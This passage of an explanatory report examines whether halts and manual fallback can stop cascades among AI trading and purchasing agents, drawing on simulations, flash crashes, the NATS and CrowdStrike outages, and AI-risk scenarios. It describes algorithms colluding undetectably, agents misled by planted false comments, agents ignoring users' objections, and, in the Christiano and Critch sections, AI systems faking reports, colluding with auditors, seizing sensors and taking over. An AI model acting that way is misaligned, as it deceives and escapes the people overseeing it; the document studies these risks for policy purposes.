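The kill function that EU law requires cancels an agent's unexecuted orders, but the agent can place them again if it still has the instruction to sell and access to the market. To prevent this, someone has to change the instruction, block the access or keep the halt in force until the reason for selling has gone.

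### Strategies that nobody chose

Traders who secretly agree to trade less aggressively so that all of them earn more are usually breaking the law. Algorithms can learn to do the same without an agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji replaced the well-informed traders in a simulated market with algorithms that learn by trial and error. The algorithms could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and made higher profits as a result.

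The algorithms learned to trade cautiously in two different ways. When prices were calm enough for the algorithms to detect what the others were doing, if one tried to take more of the profit, the rest traded more heavily, so each learned to hold back. When prices were too noisy for that, an algorithm would try trading aggressively, lose money by bad luck and give up on it too soon. All the algorithms shared this flaw in how they learned, so they became too cautious in the same way.

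The experiment involved collusion over profits rather than a crash, so it is weak evidence about halts. But it shows that inspecting one algorithm may not reveal what a group will do. A supervisor could not have found the collusion by reading messages, because the algorithms sent none. Algorithms might in principle learn to sell together ahead of a halt in the same way, but a separate experiment would be needed to test that.

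In the mutual-fund simulation mentioned earlier in connection with bank runs, learning algorithms coordinated on something that hurt them all. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, the European Central Bank working paper that describes it in full, gave the fund 50 investors, 30 of whom decide whether to withdraw. Each has one share, and anyone who leaves gets 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays gets

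*2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)*

where *θ* is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if everyone else stays but only 0.79 if the other 29 leave. It is therefore sensible to leave if most of the others will. Above a strength of about 0.77, staying is better whatever the others do.

The Q-learning investors, which learn by trial and error, handled this well while payoffs were certain. All of them left when strength was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. Anand and colleagues then made *θ* the probability that the fund's investments succeed, with investors who stayed getting nothing if the investments failed. The average payoff was the same as before, but the algorithms now learned to leave at nearly every level of strength, even when staying was clearly better.

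The learning rule explains why. Each algorithm keeps an estimate of what staying is worth, and after each round it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. At a strength of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Five failures in a row cut the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94 (1.6 × 0.9⁵), which is less than the certain 1 from leaving. The algorithm then leaves and rarely tries staying again, so it has little chance to correct the estimate. The chance of five failures in a row is 1 in 3,125, but each training run lasted 500,000 rounds. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one.

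In a real run on a fund, these algorithms would already have learned to withdraw, and a pause alone would not change that. A halt would therefore affect an algorithm that has finished learning much as it would affect a fixed program, even though nobody wrote the algorithm's rules. Anand and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers may help to curb such withdrawals, but they did not simulate one.

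Learning probably isn't always dangerous. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that learning agents can strengthen or weaken a market depending on what they are rewarded for, what information they have and how closely they coordinate. With a different rule for exploring, the investors in *Ex Machina* might not have kept avoiding a choice after it had turned out badly.

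Regulators have worried about learned behaviour for some time. Jonathan Hall's November 2026 warning about collusion, which Jakubowski reported, repeats one from May 2024. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall described "deep trading agents" that human traders might not fully understand and that might collude in ways that evade detection. He also warned heads of trading that they would be responsible if anything went wrong. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported that Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve had a similar concern, that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. Breeden added that agents' objectives could drift away from the ones their owners gave them. The evidence behind these warnings still comes mostly from simulations.

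### Acting alike without learning anything

Agents can also behave alike without adapting during the event. If thousands of accounts run on a few models, they may all interpret a headline the same way. This too weakens a halt, because a pause ends a fall only if someone returns thinking the price is too low, and a market of near-identical agents may include no one with that view.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models 64 situations with different price trends, volatility, analysts' opinions and gaps between a share's price and its true value. They removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, then compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were, the more closely their remaining trading matched. Coming from the same company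 had no clear effect on how closely two models matched, so a bank that adds a second supplier may gain less variety than it expects.

If this remaining behaviour has variance *σ²* for each model and an average correlation of *ρ* between models, the average of *N* models has variance

*ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N*

Adding models shrinks only the part of the variance divided by *N*. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were added. Ten such models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.011, while ten independent ones would reduce it to about 0.002. Even an unlimited number would reduce it only about as much as two independent models would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a similar finding from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

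The link with capability is less certain than 21 pairs might suggest, because each of the seven models appears in six of them. Similar behaviour is also not always a mistake. The part of the models' behaviour that Ross and colleagues compared includes reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, and competent traders may be right to share some of those reactions.

Other experiments have found more variety. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), some models, such as GPT-4o Mini, produced severe bubbles, while others, such as DeepSeek V3, kept prices close to the true value. Mixing a bubble-prone model with a steadier one sometimes calmed the market, but sometimes the steadier model followed the bubble-prone one. Those models are fairly old, and if similarity does rise with capability, their successors may differ less.

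Even copies of one model can make different choices. *Ex Machina* also tested 30 investors that all ran on the language model DeepSeek R1 with identical instructions. At a strength of 0.55, some expected the others to stay, so they stayed too. Others left because they assumed the worst case or treated the others as equally likely to stay or leave. Tiny numerical differences between runs could switch the model from one line of reasoning to another.

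When each investor instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, all 30 reasoned the same way, but 14 stayed and 16 left because their estimates differed. Differences in information can therefore give a market some protection even when all its agents use the same model.

That protection disappears when every agent reads the same false claim. Ross and colleagues built a market in which a share's true value jumps from $100 to $120 and later falls to $90. Language-model agents trade alongside others that buy and sell at random. In one version, every agent is told, in eight comments each round, that the displayed estimate of the share's value is 25 to 30 per cent too high. If the estimate is $120 and the price is $100, an agent that trusts the comments will conclude that the share is worth less than $100 and sell, although it ought to buy.

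When only language-model agents traded, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this test, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time. When the comments were neutral, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

This was a harsh test because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, nobody contradicted the comments, and all the agents in a given market ran on the same model. Ross and colleagues did not simulate a trading halt. A halt alone would probably not have helped, since the agents would have read the same comments when trading resumed, but it could have helped if somebody had used the time to correct the story.

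### How adaptive agents could help

The same simulated market provides some of the best evidence that AI agents could steady prices. Without the false comments, as Ross and colleagues replaced more of the random traders with language-model agents, the price stayed closer to the true value for all three models they tested. The agents bought when the share was too cheap and sold when it was too expensive, the same kind of trading that ended the flash crashes. Models that traded more forcefully did better. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, compared with $2.10 with the more cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6.

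The simulation gave its agents a noisy but useful estimate of the share's value. Real traders lacked this advantage during the 2010 flash crash, when market makers did not know whether to trust their data. Agents that buy underpriced shares may be no help in a crash if they cannot tell which shares are underpriced.

Adaptive agents may also recognise a false signal. GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held its shares when shown two old hoaxes, usually because the news was unconfirmed. A program that reacts only to price and volume cannot make that judgement. If even a minority of agents waited for confirmation, the first wave of selling would be smaller, though those agents would also have to ignore the falling price that the others caused.

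People could try to communicate directly with the agents during a cascade. In the medicines example, the harbour authority could announce that the original notice had been misread and the ships were on time. Purchasing agents that understood the announcement could cancel their double orders, while a fixed program that tracks only prices would keep buying until prices fell.

Such an announcement would not have to convince everyone. In the mutual fund of *Ex Machina*, at a strength of 0.6, an investor should stay if it is confident that at least ten of the other 29 will stay. The language-model investors could take such news into account, but the Q-learning investors had learned only what to do at each level of strength and had no way to use an announcement.

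An agent that readily believes a warning may also believe a fake one, as the experiment with false comments suggests. Agents would need a reliable way to check who sent a warning. They would also have to act on it, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes failures in which some agents carried on after receiving their user's objection.

Language-model agents might also help operators find the fault. Anand and colleagues used a second model to analyse DeepSeek's written reasoning, and could see which investors expected a run and which were avoiding the worst case. The reasoning also included a nearly correct figure for how many withdrawals would make leaving worthwhile. An operator who could read such text might have a useful first explanation of a cascade within minutes. Written reasoning can be misleading, so the operator would still need to check it against the agents' trades.

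Agents built on language models can be much slower than the trading programs of 2010. A language model can take many seconds to make one decision, and longer if several agents have to consult one another first. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading, treats this delay as a limit on how such agents can coordinate. The delay also gives people more time to intervene and makes it harder for an agent to sell just before a halt.

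Slowness also has a drawback, because a five-second pause could begin and end while an agent was still working on one decision, giving it no chance to reconsider. A halt for such agents might need to last minutes. Regulators also can't count on the agents staying slow, because an agent could leave the trading to a fast conventional program and only adjust the program's settings.

For large trading firms, much of this is still in the future. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported that human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. The traders have an interest in that forecast, but it fits Breeden's observation in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Small investors have moved faster. The broker Robinhood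 reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. *Agentic Trading* found no studies of how large numbers of such agents affect a market, so both sides of the argument still have little experience to draw on.

### Which parts of the comparison survive

In 2010 the CME stopped matching E-mini orders for five seconds. An AI agent could not have traded E-mini contracts on that exchange during the pause, however well it had adapted. Past crashes are therefore still good evidence about halts enforced from outside the agent, at least within the market those halts cover. They are much weaker evidence about what agents would do before a halt, after it or in other markets.

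Some other proposed halts work only if the agent cooperates:

| Halt | Who or what carries it out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange pauses trading | The exchange | Agents sell beforehand, trade elsewhere or resume the same plan |
| A broker blocks orders above a limit | The broker's software | The agent uses an account with another broker |
| A provider shuts down a shared model | The provider | Earlier orders still go through, and agents on other models continue |
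| An owner tells an agent to stop | The agent | It misunderstands or carries on |
| Agents obey an official warning | The agents | They miss the warning or obey a fake one |

The flash crashes provide no evidence about the last two, because the trading programs of 2010 did not have to understand a request. Breeden suggests that developers might build public policy goals into trading agents. This could make a cascade less likely, but like a halt, it would depend on the agents' cooperation, since they would have to pursue those goals under stress. Only experiments with the agents themselves can show how far to rely on that cooperation.

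It is harder to generalize to AI agents from market recoveries than from trading pauses. Prices recovered in past crashes because some traders wanted to buy while others were selling. AI agents could likewise counter a cascade, perhaps better than people, if they have sound information and do not all reach the same wrong conclusion. In the medicines example, an order cap in every wholesaler's software would limit orders regardless of what the hospitals' agents decided. A public appeal to stop hoarding might work faster and do less harm, but only if enough of the agents believed it.

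## Whether work can go on by hand once the agents are off

Suppose every firm in the medicines example switches off its agents that evening, and the cascade ends. Patients still need their prescriptions the next morning, so staff have to count stock, take orders and send out lorries themselves. If they can't, the firms will soon have to turn the agents back on, perhaps before anyone has fixed what went wrong.

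Manual fallback has five parts, and a firm can lose any one of them while keeping the other four:

| Part | What a medicines wholesaler needs | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| People | Enough staff to take and check orders | The firm gives the order clerks other jobs |
| Skill | Someone who knows which drug can replace another | The clerks stay, but have not handled an order for three years |
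| Equipment | Phones, screens and forms that work without the agent | The firm cancels its old ordering software |
| Records | A current list of stock and unfilled orders | The only list is hours out of date |
| Capacity | Enough speed to keep up with demand | Ten clerks can handle a tenth of the orders |

Keeping all five costs money every year, and a firm gets nothing back until the automated system stops.

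### Why people lose the skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to erode the skills people need when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over in an emergency. Emergencies are rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets practice from routine work.

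Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. It is then hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from the operator's correction.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. People who took over from AI agents during a cascade would not have that time, and they might inherit hundreds of half-finished transactions.

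Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to cover general strategies as well as known emergencies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Firms are probably also least willing to pay for training on a system that almost never fails.

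The argument is convincing, but it does not say how quickly skill fades or how much of it people lose.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

A study of Polish doctors is one of the few to measure how well people work without AI after they have begun using it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well doctors did without this software before and after their clinics began using it.

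Four clinics introduced the software in late 2021 and then had it on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average. The main comparison covers only examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

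Lost skill is only one possible explanation, because the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the study did not record how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they do most of the searching. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing withdrawal times an important gap and thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably still affect the result.

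The results with AI are also a reason for caution. Using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but trials generally find that such software raises detection, so something else about the patients or clinics may have changed.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. If so, the doctors may have picked up a bad habit rather than lost an ability, and might recover quickly once they knew the software was gone for good. Even if the result is taken at face value, working without the software was still a usable fallback, since the doctors found adenomas about four-fifths as often as before.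 But they had used the software part-time for only three months, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of ten years' use.

### Ukraine's power grid, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. They opened breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). About 225,000 customers lost power. The attack tested whether staff could restore a service without the computers they normally used, although it was not a cascade.

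The attackers tried to keep the Ukrainian power companies from carrying on by hand. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, says the attackers erased files and disabled communication devices at the substations. They also scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) adds that thousands of fake calls kept customers from reporting outages.

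Staff went to the substations, switched them to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. All the customers had power again within three to six hours, according to the security training organisation SANS.

This is good evidence that manual fallback can work, but the job was unusually well suited to it. Once a crew has closed a breaker, electricity flows without further work, and the crews had only dozens of sites to visit. Running the grid afterwards was harder, and two months later all three companies were still operating under constraints. SANS also warned that utilities more dependent on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

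### Sixty flight plans an hour

Manual work did much worse when it had to keep up with a continuous flow of work. Before a flight enters UK airspace, software at the air traffic control company NATS takes the British part of the route from its flight plan and passes it to controllers. At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that included the code DVL, which can mean either Devil's Lake in North Dakota or Deauville in France. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. It then shut down, as designed, to keep false data from controllers. Within about 20 seconds, the backup had received the same plan and shut down too.

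When the flight planning system failed, staff had to type in flight plans by hand. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software typically processed about 800 plans an hour in busy periods, while staff could manage about 60. The control centre at Swanwick in southern England had seven terminals for the work. The centre at Prestwick in Scotland also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a complete plan.

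The controllers' system held flight plans for the next four hours, but these were going out of date because aircraft change their route, speed and height, and staff had to enter those changes by hand as well. NATS estimated that it would need to restrict flights after about two hours, when changes would be arriving faster than staff could type them. In its own investigation, NATS concluded that storing more than four hours of plans would bring little or no benefit, since the extra plans would be out of date by the time controllers needed them.

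NATS kept the skies safe by letting fewer aircraft in:

| Time | Limit on flights per hour in UK airspace |
|---|---|
| From 11:00 | 360 |
| From 12:30 | 60 |
| From 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 to 18:03 | NATS gradually removed the limits |

Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure. If airlines had kept filing 800 plans an hour and staff had entered 60, the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour, to about 4,400. A repaired system can clear a backlog only with the capacity it has left after dealing with new work, so the time needed is

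*(a − m) × t/(c − a)*

where *a* is the amount of work arriving each hour, *m* the amount people can do by hand, *t* the length of the outage in hours and *c* the hourly capacity after the repair. With a capacity of 900 plans an hour, clearing the backlog would take about 44 hours. Doubling the manual rate to 120 would reduce that only to about 40 hours, whereas halving the outage would reduce it to 22.

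The repair could probably have been faster. The specialist engineer was on call at home, tried to fix the fault remotely, and then took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted the software's manufacturer only after four hours, and the manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

In practice, airlines cancelled or delayed flights, so the backlog was of passengers rather than flight plans. About three-quarters of the planned flights operated that day, but the backlog lasted for the rest of the week. If aircraft are normally 90 per cent full, the passengers from one cancelled flight need the spare seats on nine others. The review estimated that more than 700,000 people were affected and that the total cost was probably £75 million to £100 million.

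NATS calculated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80 per cent of the automatic capacity during the busiest seven months, for £10.75 million a year. On those figures, the staff would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years and they prevented its entire cost. The software had run for almost five years without causing a delay, and NATS expected that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The review accepted that full manual cover was not worthwhile.

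That seems sensible for one company facing one rare fault. But if every firm reasons the same way and a halt switches off all their agents on the same day, none will be able to keep up by hand or have staff to lend.

### Repairing one machine at a time

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that made Windows computers crash. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to restart each of them in a special mode and delete a file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a recovery key.

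At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours of work. On 25 July, six days after the outage, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were back online. In the air traffic failure, engineers could restore the whole service from one place after removing a single flight plan from a queue.

Halting AI agents could resemble either case. If the agents stop cleanly, their owners may be able to restart them centrally. If they leave half-finished orders and payments in thousands of other firms' systems, people may have to check each transaction by hand, long after the cascade has ended.

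### Substitutes other than people

A firm does not need clerks to take over if a backup system can do the work. On 30 July 2025 NATS had a radar problem, and engineers switched to a backup system. CIR Magazine's *Airlines demand answers over air traffic control outage* reported that the fault lasted only 20 minutes but led to more than 150 cancellations and thousands of delays. A NATS spokeswoman quoted in Insurance Journal (2025) said the company had reduced traffic during the switch to ensure safety.

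In a cascade, a simple substitute for the agents may work better than a sophisticated one. In the medicines example, wholesalers could send every pharmacy and hospital what it used in an average week last month. This would need only old records, and it would break the feedback loop because rumours and prices would not affect the orders. Suppose a wholesaler handles 10,000 orders a day and the repeat order suits 95 per cent of them. Handling the other 500 by hand, at five minutes each, would take about six people a full day, compared with more than 110 people for all 10,000. This would work less well each week as patients' needs changed, and it would work badly in an epidemic.

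The Bank of England has been considering more elaborate backups for banks, mainly because of cyberattacks. In the June 2026 speech in Sintra, Breeden asked whether important firms should be able to switch to completely separate systems, or quickly rebuild their core systems from "bare metal", by reinstalling everything on empty machines. A third possibility was for one bank to take over another's basic functions. Breeden's model was Power Banking, a programme launched in Ukraine in 2022, in which banks keep a shared network of branches open during blackouts.

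The Cyprus Mail reported that by October the Bank was working with banks on such recovery options, and that supervisors had encouraged the largest banks to examine bare-metal plans. It uses "bare-metal" for a system that is entirely independent of a bank's main technology and can take over from it. In 2016 SANS and E-ISAC had already recommended the idea of rebuilding from nothing to electricity companies, calling it a "cyber blackstart".

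These options protect against different failures. Rebuilding from bare metal helps if an attacker has corrupted the software, but not much if the agents worked as designed, because the rebuilt system would contain the same agents with the same instructions. A separate system helps with that problem only if it makes decisions differently. Another bank can step in if it has the customers' records and some spare capacity, but in a run driven by AI agents it might be losing deposits too.

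### When one fault stops both systems

A substitute is no use if the same fault stops both it and the main system. NATS's main and backup flight-plan systems were in different rooms, with separate hardware, power supplies and data feeds. But they ran the same software, so the same flight plan stopped both. NATS and the manufacturer told the review that the backup was mainly meant to protect against hardware failures. NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but cost was a major obstacle to doing so elsewhere.

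Faults that stop both the main system and its backup can make the backup much less reliable, even if they are a small share of all faults. Suppose a backup fails on its own one time in 100. If one in ten of the faults that stop the main system also stops the backup, the chance that the backup fails when it is needed is about 11 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01). Reducing the backup's own failure rate to one in 1,000 would lower this only to about 10 per cent, while removing the shared faults would lower it to 1 per cent.

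AI agents could share faults in less obvious ways than two copies of a program do. A backup agent from another company may still misread the same harbour notice, since language models often give the same wrong answers. It may also use the same cloud provider or receive the same faulty security update. A repeat order based on last month's use avoids the misreading, but the computer that sends it could still rely on that cloud provider or receive that update.

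People who do the work by hand share fewer of these faults, which is a good reason to keep some of these workers even when a substitute exists. But they are not fully independent either. During the 2023 failure, a NATS engineer could not log in with the correct password because the running server did not have the database needed to check it, which contributed to a 26-minute delay.

### Whether firms keep and rehearse a fallback

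There is very little evidence on whether firms could do by hand the work they have given to AI agents. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many firms could do this work another way, or how many have tried. The colonoscopy study is relevant to whether people keep their skills, but the software in it only advised doctors and did not act by itself.

Experience with older software is not very encouraging. The Independent's *Air traffic control meltdown inquiry highlights ‘lack of pre-planning’* (2024) reported that the inquiry into the 2023 air traffic control failure found no sign that the organisations involved had ever rehearsed together for such an incident. They held their first joint exercise in February 2025, about 18 months after the failure, and plan to hold one every year. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August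 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) lists 32 of the 34 recommendations as complete or built into continuing work. One of the two still open in December 2025 was for NATS to review its contingency arrangements so that as many flights as possible could continue during a disruption. The regulator wanted more evidence of progress before closing it.

Aviation is closely regulated and had just learned an expensive lesson, so firms with neither advantage may well be less prepared. In British finance, only a minority of firms surveyed in 2026 had tested a plan for leaving a cloud provider, which is a related but different problem from working without agents.

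Because AI agents are new, many of the people who oversee a purchasing agent in 2026 have probably placed orders themselves. Bainbridge described a similar stage in industrial plants, where automated systems relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Unless firms pay to train people in work they rarely do, a halt may therefore be harder to live with in ten years than it is today, even if the agents don't change.

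## Cascades too slow to look like an emergency

In a slower version of the medicines example, no agent misreads anything. Wholesalers' agents give slightly better terms to pharmacies whose own agents reply at once, because those deals cost less to handle. Pharmacies where a person still places the orders pay a little more and wait a little longer, and every year a few of them close. After ten years, medicines are cheaper than before in most towns, but many villages have no pharmacy, and hardly anyone at the wholesalers remembers how to supply one. This is still a cascade, but nobody would think of using a kill switch on any single day of it.

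A slow cascade could give people years to respond in time, which should strengthen the sceptic's case, but it also lacks the sudden event that would prompt them to act. Nobody has observed a catastrophic cascade of this kind among AI agents, so the case for worrying rests on scenarios and theory. The evidence about how societies respond comes from other kinds of slow harm.

### The production web

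The best-known scenario comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted on 31 March 2021. It describes a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Technology companies sell software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job.
2. Companies that do not use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
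3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and trade more and more with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, so they no longer need anything from companies outside the web.
4. Within a few years software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
5. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit.
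6. People receive plenty of very cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.
7. People eventually agree that the companies threaten their survival, but by then they depend on them for basic needs. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer live.

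Critch then describes other versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax theirs to keep up. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, and officials find that it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

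Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever participants carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It makes little difference who walks in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. In the production web, competition makes the process robust, because a company that slows down loses business to one that does not.

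If Critch is right, stopping one company or correcting one AI system would achieve little. The earlier estimate of how many agents a halt must cover depends on nobody taking over the stopped firms' business, but in the production web somebody always does. Critch therefore wants researchers to work on the rules under which companies compete as well as on individual systems.

The early steps of the story are fairly easy to believe, since firms do copy rivals' cost savings. Critics objected mostly to the last step, which is much harder to believe.

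### Would the software warn its owners?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked in the comments why companies would harm their own shareholders if their software was aligned, meaning that it did what its owners wanted. He argued that an aligned automated chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. Christiano concluded that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned.

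Critch answered that the software might give the warning and the board might overrule it. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly. The board then decides that the meetings slow the company down and tells the software to act without them. The software may point out that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree to stop, partly because of competition law.

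Christiano replied that software which satisfies a board at each decision, while drifting away from what the board really wants, is a standard example of misalignment, so he and Critch disagreed partly about what that word means. They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to keep people in charge. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He roughly estimated that a group that saved 95 per cent of its income in a world that saved 99 per cent would lose about half its share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is nearer a third.) Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but expected companies that ignored human values to gain a decisive lead early on.

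How long governments have to act depends on how much faster automated companies grow than companies that keep people in charge. Suppose the companies run by people start with half of a market and grow by 3 per cent a year. After 20 years, they still have 45 per cent of the market if their automated rivals grow by 4 per cent a year, but they have 28 per cent if the rivals grow by 8 per cent, and only 3 per cent if the rivals grow by 23 per cent. A modest tax or subsidy could keep people in charge indefinitely in the first case, but governments would have to act within a few years in the last.

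The researcher Carl Shulman argued that governments would act. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about 40 per cent of the world economy and an even larger share of AI and computing. These powers regulate companies and even invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their own AI advisers honestly told leaders that the present course would kill everyone, including them, Shulman expected them to respond more as they have to the threat of nuclear war than as they have to climate change.

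Critch answered that no single change may be large enough to bring the leaders together. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values, but a business culture that cares only about growth gradually takes hold in one of them. By the time it threatens the other country, the first country's leaders have too little power left to suppress it, and the second lets a similar culture grow to compete. Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that a gradual loss of control of this general kind, involving two or more cultures, will cause human extinction this century. That figure is a personal judgement and does not come from a model.

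Shulman's argument is convincing if the advisers can forecast the disaster clearly, but weaker if they can say only that the risk has risen slightly again this year. Governments have often put off acting on that sort of warning. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety, may have given the fairest summary. He said the story depends on both misaligned systems and a failure to coordinate, and stops being plausible if people largely fix either problem. Critch agreed.

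### When every report is good

Christiano's own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, appeared a week later, on 7 April 2021. In it, people notice problems and respond to them for years, but their responses gradually leave them unable to tell whether things are going well or are only reported to be going well.

In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and defence in ways people can no longer follow, so people judge the systems by their results. Early on, some of the results are false. An investment adviser puts clients' money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after making sure that messages from the city will still look fine.

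Each time, people improve the checks. They penalise a system whenever a later audit corrects its figures, they audit the auditors, and they install so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing. This works for a long time, because the easiest way to avoid a bad report is to avoid the bad outcome. But the training only rewards systems for the absence of bad reports. Machines come to build the sensors, carry the data and investigate the complaints, and eventually it becomes easier for them to control all the reports at once than to prevent bad outcomes. The machines then seize the sensors and data centres and stop anyone who tries to intervene.

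The story therefore ends with a sudden event after a slow decline. People could have shut everything down earlier, but any country that did so alone would have become militarily irrelevant. People also had watchdog systems trained to find alarming problems, but these systems always found some. People could not tell the real warnings from the false ones, so they stopped listening.

Christiano did not offer this story as a forecast. It assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than he expected and that society handles AI more competently than he expected. He also thought the story would be much less frightening if events took longer than the roughly three years he had in mind, because people would have time to solve the problems. This supports the sceptic's view that time helps, but extra time is useful only while people can check what is happening without relying on the systems they are checking.

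### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions cannot work without them. Wages make up around 60 per cent of US economic output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

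If AI does the work, those needs shrink. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

The comparison is some of the paper's best real-world evidence, but it has limits. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it still is, so institutions may outlast the needs that created them, at least for a few decades. Norway also still depends on its people's work and taxes, whereas the states Kulveit and colleagues imagine would not.

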